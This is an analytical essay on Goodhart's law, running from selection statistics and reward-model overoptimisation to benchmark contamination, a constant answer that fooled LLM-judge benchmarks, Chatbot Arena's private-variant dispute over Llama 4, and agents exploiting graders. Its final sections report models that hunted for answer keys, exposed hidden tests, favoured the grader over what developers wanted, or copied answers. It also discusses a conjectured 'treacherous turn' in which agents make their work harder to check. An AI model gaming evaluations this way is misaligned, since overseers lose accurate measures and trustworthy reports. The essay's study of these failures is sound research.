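One objection to the classification is that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. A seven-footer is still a better bet than a shorter player, so using the measure doesn't make it work less well. In the admission example, the correlation between score and preparation is 0.71 among all applicants but only 0.38 among the top tenth, whose scores are so close together that luck explains more of the differences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that with bell-curved noise this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. But the slope of preparation on score stays at one half, and stricter selection still gives the college better-prepared students. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination "benign". The objection seems right about Goodhart's own sentence, because the regularity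 doesn't collapse, but an evaluator who expects the winner to be as good as the score is still making a mistake.

Critics also object that the adversarial type is too broad, since it covers both lying about one's height and rigging an electricity market. It is also defined by who is involved, while the other three types are defined by how the measure relates to the goal, so a single case can belong to two categories.

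People who have tried to use the classification have had trouble deciding where some cases belong. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) sorted known failures of AI systems. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. They classed this as extremal, and an agent that overwrites its own reward function as causal. They weren't sure where the adversarial type belonged, since an adversary can exploit any difference between measure and goal. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a person who gains status and finds that others agree with them more. Nobody is hostile, yet agreement has become weaker evidence of being right, and the post leaves open whether this is adversarial or regressional. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies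 people who respond to a scoring rule they know, and classes the result as causal.

Manheim replies that failures involving several parties are the same failures that occur with a single party, but are caused by conflicting goals or a lack of coordination, and don't require malice. Fishing fleets that each take a sustainable catch from their own waters can together destroy a fish population. Two pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until an ordinary biology textbook was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

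If Manheim is right, "adversarial" describes what made the measure and the goal diverge, while the other three labels describe how they diverged. A single failure can therefore be both adversarial and one of the other three types.

| How measure and goal separate | Nobody exploits the measure | Somebody exploits the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for luck | The top applicant had a good day | A Kaggle contestant uses wacky boosting |
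| Selection of extreme cases | The marking bug happens to produce the top script | An applicant writes a script that triggers the bug |
| A change to the measure alone | Someone plays basketball to grow taller | A teacher alters answer sheets |

The failures in the right-hand column need different remedies. Quantilization protects against the marking bug as long as the bug affects only one script in a thousand. If applicants learn how to trigger it, it may affect half the scripts, and choosing from the top tenth no longer helps. Manheim likewise warns that such limits on optimisation don't defend against a party that is trying to exploit them.

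In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), Mateusz drops the distinction and treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about causes. An adversary is then just one way the world can change between when the evaluator learns about it and when the evaluator acts. That is true, but it puts applicants, who respond when a college re-estimates its slope, in the same category as the weather, which isn't affected when forecasters update their models.

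### The same effort with and without knowledge

If knowledge of the measure matters in its own right, it should make a difference when everything else stays the same. Suppose two applicants have the same ability, reward for passing and number of competitors, and each has ten hours to prepare for a test. An hour of study adds 0.1 to real preparation and 0.1 to the score. The marking software also gives higher marks to one of ten stock essay formats. An hour spent practising that format adds 0.3 to the score and nothing to preparation, while practising the other nine adds nothing to either.

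An applicant who doesn't know which format works would raise her score by only 0.03 an hour on average by practising a random one, so she studies instead. Ten hours of study raise both her score and her preparation by 1. An applicant who knows the right format practises it for ten hours, which raises her score by 3 but leaves her preparation unchanged. Both applicants are under the same pressure, so the whole difference comes from knowing the format.

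The result is similar if both applicants aim for the same score instead of spending the same time. To gain one point, the informed applicant needs three hours and twenty minutes and learns nothing, while the uninformed one needs ten hours and learns the subject.

But if the uninformed applicant can retake the test, she can work out the right format from her scores, much as the contestant in the ten-question quiz worked out the answers. After enough attempts, the two applicants become hard to tell apart.

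### Training that exploits a grader it knows nothing about

AI developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimised heavily against a reward model. In place of human judgement, they used a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained a proxy reward model to imitate the gold one, then optimised against the proxy in two ways. They either generated many answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, or used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards behaviour that scores well.

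As the proxy score went up, the gold score first rose and then fell. Simple noise can't cause that fall, since under regressional Goodhart a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the grader's training data, so the grader rewards length even where extra length no longer helps.

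For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score roughly follows

gold score = d × (α − β log d),

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting behaviour. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at about 5 when d is 20, and is back to zero when d reaches 55. Developers can postpone the decline by training a new grader at intervals on fresh judgements. Under some simplifying assumptions, using k graders in turn adds β × d × log k to the gold score. This reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the part due to noise.

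Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their results, because the models of 2022 were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that their formulas might stop working once models became powerful enough to do so.

Reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into either column of the table. The procedure contains no description of the grader and no plan to deceive it. It makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the resulting behaviour can fit the grader's weaknesses as closely as if somebody had studied them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from this literature that the gap is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". The example of the two applicants with ten hours each suggests that this is only partly right. The grader must have weaknesses, but what an optimiser knows can determine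 how quickly it finds them and whether it uses them.

If the developers replaced the grader without further training, a model that had merely acquired a habit of writing long answers would keep writing them, even if the new grader penalised length. This is extremal Goodhart. A model that had learned to work out what its grader rewards could switch to short answers as soon as it had evidence of the change. This case is adversarial if the model is also pursuing something other than what its developers want, and training alone may produce such a model. According to *Embedded Agency*, a search through a large enough range of possibilities is bound to include some that carry out adversarial strategies.

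How an optimiser gets its information also affects which defences work. Hiding a grader's design can stop a person who would otherwise read it, but does little against a training process that uses only the scores.

### Severe harm with no adversary

In the theory, some of the worst outcomes can occur even when nobody knows anything about the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two degrees of damage from extreme errors. In one of their cases, the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common than under a bell curve. Beyond a certain point, stricter selection brings no further gain, which they call weak Goodhart.

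If the error follows a power law, extreme values are more common still, and the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers can become negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart. Suppose the cut-off score is 10 and errors above any given threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. Candidates whose true quality is 1 need an error of at least 9 to get through, so those who do have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Candidates whose true quality is 0 need an error of at least 10, so those who get through have an average error of 15 and an average score of 15, which is higher than the average for the better candidates.

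With errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal doesn't justify selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. As long as the error is independent of the goal, though, the average quality of the selected candidates falls no lower than that of a random choice.

If large errors are more common among bad options, the goal can get worse without limit as the measure rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

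El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure captured the user's original taste correctly but gave it ten times too much weight, so it underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the goal. Neither the user nor the algorithm was gaming anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

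In their follow-up, Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the goal and the error to be related from the start. They use "strong" more strictly, for cases where the goal falls to its lowest possible value. In their main example, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and an option can have a very large error only if it does very little for the goal. Selecting options that score above 100 leaves an average goal of about one ten-thousandth under one setting for the errors, and about one millionth under a setting that makes extreme errors rarer. Rarer extreme errors do more harm here because an option has to be even worse to have one. Majka and El-Mhamdi state that they did not consider adversarial players.

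*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can know in advance how common extreme errors are. That ignorance is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that extreme errors are common. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its own model, that a capable enough agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A proxy with much less information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The result depends on how well the agent can optimise and doesn't assume that it knows who wrote the proxy or why.

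### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish optimisers that take an evaluation as it is from those that make it less effective. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. In their version, an AI agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on the developers' real goal, which it has absorbed to some extent.

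For this setting they prove that the agent puts less effort than it should into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Suppose quality has two equally important aspects, only one of which is scored, and the score and the real goal influence the agent equally. Let the quality of each aspect be the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent has ten hours, the best division is five and five. Instead it spends eight on the scored aspect and two on the other, and total quality is about 5% lower than with an even split. The theorem guarantees some loss, but the loss may be small. The result doesn't depend on what the agent knows, only on the agent behaving as if it were weighing these rewards.

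A second result concerns agents that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds an aspect of quality, and that each pair of tools which affect each other adds further ones. If every pair does, 10 tools produce 55 aspects and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five aspects per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

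Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must therefore become more severe without limit, but this doesn't follow from their first result. In the square-root example, if each scored aspect keeps the same reward, the agent loses 5% of the achievable quality when the evaluation covers half the aspects, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and only 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. An evaluation that scores almost nothing draws little effort away from everything else. Low coverage is most harmful when a lot depends on the few things covered. If developers concentrate the whole reward on the tenth they can score, the loss is 45%.

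All of this belongs to what Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime, in which the evaluation stays fixed. In their Campbell regime, named after Campbell's law, the agent spends some of its effort making the evaluation less effective. It can do this without touching the grader's code, for example by producing work that is harder to judge.

Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a threshold of capability below which an agent puts all its effort into the task. Each further hour of honest work brings a smaller gain, so at some point a very capable agent would get more from making its work harder to check. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent might therefore leave its developers worse off. Wang and Huang connect this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. In their version, the agent's goals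 stay the same while the relative benefit of the two kinds of effort changes. A complete proof would require showing that the advantage of degrading the evaluation keeps growing with capability, which they haven't done.

Covering more aspects of quality can help when the evaluation is fixed. But if the agent can degrade the evaluation faster than people can improve it, extra coverage may achieve little, so Wang and Huang recommend making the existing checks harder to degrade.

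Their conjectures also depend on the assumption that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable. Coverage could shrink without any strategy by the agents, because more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work. An experimenter could look for strategy by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once when the grader's score counts and once when it doesn't. If complexity were the only cause, the work would be equally hard to grade both times.

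## Tuning for the test: language-model benchmarks and leaderboards, 2023–2026

Training can exploit a grader without any knowledge of how the grader works. The companies that run the training know much more about how their models are measured, because they can read the public benchmarks, try out the graders, and see which scores customers and journalists pay attention to.

A company has at least three ways to raise a model's score without improving the model. It can train the model on leaked test questions, which can also happen by accident. It can train the model on tasks similar to those in the test. It can also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Researchers agree that nobody should train on the test questions, but they disagree about whether the other two practices are acceptable. A check that detects one practice can easily miss the others.

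### A fresh copy of a school-maths test

OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, in 2021. It became a standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning, and anyone could download it with the answers. To find out how much of the models' success came from memory, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) produced a substitute, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They took the idea from Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs.

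The new problems had to be as hard as the old ones. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and composed a new one with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the two answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models do worse with large numbers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems.

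A small difference in difficulty had made the drop in accuracy on ImageNet hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether their new problems differed in difficulty from the old ones in GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older language models, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

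Some newer models did worse on the new problems, with the largest drop about 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the most advanced models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, chance alone moves a score of 70% by about 1.3 percentage points, so a small gap could be due to chance, but the largest ones can't plausibly be. A difference in difficulty can't explain them either, because it should have affected all the models.

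Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K, since a model assigns a higher probability to text it has memorised. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Memorising the questions was probably one of several causes.

A model with an inflated score could still be fairly good. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. A model that does equally well on both tests may still have seen GSM8K in training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it had become good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without relying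 on memorized answers.

By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Contamination remains a problem for newer benchmarks, and developers can't remove it just by searching their training data for the test questions. *BAITBENCH*, a 2026 study of AI agents that take shortcuts, summarises earlier evidence that such searches miss paraphrased questions and training sets derived from benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning. Outsiders can't repeat this kind of check on a model whose training data are secret.

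### Practice on the kind of task

GSM1k could not detect whether a model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems, because such training raises scores on new problems as much as on old ones. The supervised retest in Chicago had the same limitation.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this kind of preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and they don't regard it as misconduct. Some developers mix exam-style questions and answers into the text a model first learns from. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores, which prepares the model for the test even if nobody has written a practice question.

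They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices at about that time. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the level below which models can only guess. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

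Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Many older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so that result alone doesn't prove that practice caused the lead, but two further experiments make that explanation more convincing. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only one of two groups of older models, that group gained a lead of similar size. The lead disappeared when they trained both groups. The second experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that evaluators normally score by checking which answer the model assigns the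 highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no advantage in that format. They did have one when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple-choice ones like those in MMLU, whereas a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

On MMLU, then, the newer models had mostly become better at taking multiple-choice tests, a skill few users need. The GSM8K result is harder to judge, because a model that has worked through 600,000 mathematics problems may well be better at mathematics, which would make the practice an improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense. The newer models' lead may therefore have had value, even though the equal scores show that it was easy to acquire.

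Either way, unequal preparation made the published comparisons misleading. Model rankings changed significantly after the extra training, and some model families that had looked clearly superior no longer did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before a comparison. In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend making this a standard part of benchmarking, because without it benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are supposed to test similar skills. The remedy takes computing time and needs suitable practice material, which may not exist. The evaluator also has to be able to train the model, which a company that sells access to it may not allow.

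### One answer to every question

Companies can study the grader as well as the questions. By 2024 several popular benchmarks used a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 picked the better of two answers to each of 805 requests, one from the model being tested and one from a reference model. The judge's prompt was public.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the request. The text answered none of the requests, and a person would never have preferred it. Texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, but one that exploited the automatic judge's known instructions did far better.

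| Benchmark | Best genuine model, verified result | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

Zheng and colleagues assumed that the benchmarks' questions were secret and refined their constant answer on other, public questions. Keeping the benchmarks' questions private would therefore not have stopped them. AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for answer length to counter gaming, because judges tend to favour long answers. The constant answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

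This was a demonstration and did not uncover real cheating. Anyone who read the submitted answers would have noticed the trick. The judge was a 2023 model, so the figures don't show how well the trick would work on graders in 2026. A company is more likely to learn what a judge tends to score highly, such as length and tidy formatting, and train its model to produce it, which also works with human judges.

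### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as an academic project and is now called Arena, ranks models by human votes. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because visitors keep asking new questions, memorising an old test should be of little use.

Counting wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength π and assumes that

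probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

Suppose A has strength 4, B has 2 and C has 1. Then A should beat B in two votes out of three, B should beat C equally often, and A should beat C in four out of five, even if A and C have never been compared directly. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The published rating is a logarithm of the strength. As in chess ratings, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

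The calculation assumes that the votes are a fair sample, that a chain of comparisons links all the models, and that testing conditions stay the same. In practice, conditions change. The share of requests in languages other than English, for example, rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. If Arena had stopped testing a good multilingual model in 2023, the model's rating would still reflect the smaller share of non-English requests at that time.

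### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. The researchers say they began the study after noticing how seldom Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors.

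Their most serious complaint was that a company could privately test several unreleased models under code names, see the ratings, and publish only the one it liked. Singh and colleagues counted these models by collecting 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models don't always answer such questions correctly.

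Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gave companies data, because each test brought in real requests from visitors. Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka took part in more than 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data over the whole period and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

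Old requests are useful because visitors repeat themselves, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a company could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three different data mixtures. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests chosen from Arena, with GPT-4o judging each answer against that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

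| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the model's MMLU score fell slightly. This is training on the test task again, but with material that only some competitors could get in large amounts. The model may also have become better at answering ordinary people's questions, which MMLU, a multiple-choice test, wouldn't measure.

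Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every model it tested, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, and retire the same share of open and proprietary models. They also wanted it to show visitors the pairs whose results were most uncertain, and to list every model it had retired. By their count, Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models but had listed only 47 as retired.

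### Arena's reply and the size of the luck

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many private models as LMArena's system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in future that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that a newcomer could have read the policy without realising this was allowed.

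They also objected that the 112% figure came from a different benchmark. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of requests and an AI judge, so the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, for the same reason that the college's old slope of 0.5 didn't hold once coaching began. The objection is sound, because the experiment shows a large gain on Arena-like requests with an AI judge, but not how much of that gain human voters would have noticed.

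The two sides disagreed most about how much a company gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this, and their paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own simulation, using real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

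A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if all the variants are equally good. A model matched against equals wins half its votes on average. After n votes, its share of wins has a standard error, or typical deviation due to luck, of 1/(2√n), which is 0.9 percentage points for 3,000 votes. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is about 6 points after 3,000 votes and about 11 after 1,000. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is 2.0 standard errors above the mean, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 above.

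| Equally good variants tested | Best one's luck, in standard errors | Excess rating, 3,000 votes each | Excess rating, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Luck alone would give a company 50 extra points from 20 variants only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes. The 17-point gap between the two identical Cohere models was ordinary statistical noise, as LMArena said. Their ratings had margins of error of about 21 points either way, and two identical models measured with that precision will differ by about 12 points on average. Singh and colleagues were also right that a company benefits from this noise if it can publish the higher rating and withhold the lower one.

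Fresh votes remove this kind of bias. A variant that got lucky with its first 3,000 voters is no more likely than any other to be lucky with the next 3,000. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 old ones, the old votes make up three fifths of the total, and an excess of 13 points falls to about 8. After 27,000 new votes, it falls to about 1. If Arena counted only the new votes, the bias would disappear immediately, though the rating would be less precise at first.

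Variants of a model are rarely equally good, however. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, criticises Singh and colleagues for mixing up luck with real differences between variants. It argues that finding the variant people really prefer is "part of a benchmark's job". But voters can really prefer a variant for reasons that have little to do with how useful its answers are.

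Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ratings of 27 variants vary for three unrelated reasons. Luck contributes a variance of 25, differences in usefulness contribute 75, and differences in style that please voters without helping them contribute 150. The total variance is 250, so the standard deviation is about 16 points, and the best variant will lead the average one by about 32. As in the college admission example, each source accounts for a share of the lead in proportion to its variance, so about 3 points are luck, 10 are usefulness and 19 are style. New votes, however many, will remove the 3 points of luck but leave the 19 points of style, because new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

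### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's press release highlighted an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place, The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The rating belonged to a different version, which Meta called an "experimental chat version" and didn't offer for download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

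Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model's answers were long, elaborately formatted and full of emoticons. Arena's optional style control setting estimates how much voters favour length and formatting and subtracts the effect. With this setting on, the model dropped from second place to fifth. The experimental version still ranked far above the downloadable one, so either the adjustment missed much of what voters liked about the style or the two versions differed in other ways too.

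Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden what Meta did, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

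Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, soon confirmed the tuning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said Meta would pay more attention to how people used its products.

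Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the Financial Times. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, posted in January 2026, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit", that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving on poor terms and, as The Decoder noted, had barely been involved with the company's language models since the first Llama. His account still fits what Arena found, and it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, since a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

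Private testing probably helped Meta find the version it promoted. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but it describes a provider that tested 27 variants privately and then released one publicly, which ranked second. Luck could have added about 13 points to the best variant's score. New votes would have removed that gain, but they would have done little to remove any advantage the model got from using emoticons.

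How serious this was depends on what Arena is supposed to measure. The organisers wrote, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". If Arena is meant to find the model whose answers people like best in a short, blind comparison, a charming style should count. But companies and journalists usually cite the ranking as evidence of how capable a model is. On an index of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the downloadable Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, a respectable position but well below second.

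### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has changed its rules several times since the dispute. In May 2025, it began to mark a model's rating as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark stayed until 2,000 people had voted after the model's release (LMArena, 2025). In September 2025, Arena replaced it with a "preliminary" mark for every model that had gone through anonymous testing (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). This mark stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena does not say how many.

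Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include some of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for but not the two they considered most urgent.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Companies see private results first and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit the number of private variants | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit |
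| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Favour the pairs with the most uncertain results | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, though most have more. With only 1,000, the rating of the best of 27 equally good variants would start about 22 points too high, so the "preliminary" mark matters. Arena could remove the bias faster by counting only votes cast after a model's release. It did something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1.

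Arena has also made it harder to repeat what Meta did. A company that wants a rating published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of Arena's rules, already contained this requirement. A company can still tune a model to please voters if it releases that same model to everyone. Arena also continues to give companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

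Arena relies on statistical corrections to counter voters' biases. In May 2026 it found two new biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, which starts in the middle of an ordinary conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, much as style control does for length and formatting. This works for biases that Arena has noticed and can measure, but a company that privately tests dozens of variants may find something else that voters like before Arena does.

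## When the model itself exploits the grader, 2025–2026

Meta's staff chose which version of Llama 4 to show to Arena's voters. The model only answered requests, and could neither see nor change the votes. Evaluators now test many models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can run commands, edit files and search the web. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that these tests cover valuable work such as debugging software, but that agents can also use their tools to cheat.

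An agent that repairs software needs permission to read the project's files and run its tests. The same permission may let it find a stored answer or alter the results the grader uses. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing the intended task.

### Habits from training and discoveries during the test

Some reward hacking is only a habit learned in training. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training reinforced those answers, and OpenAI then trained new models on them. By this explanation, the habit could develop without the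 model having any information about its grader.

Other cases are hard to explain unless the model investigated the test while taking it. Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark while taking a web-search test called BrowseComp, and went looking for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to expose the evaluators' hidden tests. Training might have taught it to try this, but it had to get the content of those tests from the task itself.

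Training can also teach a model to pay attention to graders in general. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 extra training that instilled beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and about what its grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and Rogero reports that this preference grew as training progressed. A model like this can act on whatever it learns about a new grader, so replacing the grader might not solve the problem, as it would if the model had only learned a fixed habit.

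Blocking a single shortcut may not help much either. When the team behind the Chinese model family Qwen blocked some ways of reaching the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands. A good agent also tries another command when a legitimate one fails, so this isn't necessarily a sign of cunning.

### Near-perfect scores with no task solved

The programming model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, according to its developers, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software projects' histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected incidents like this and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They also built BenchJack, a program that searches benchmarks for such flaws before an agent under test can find them.

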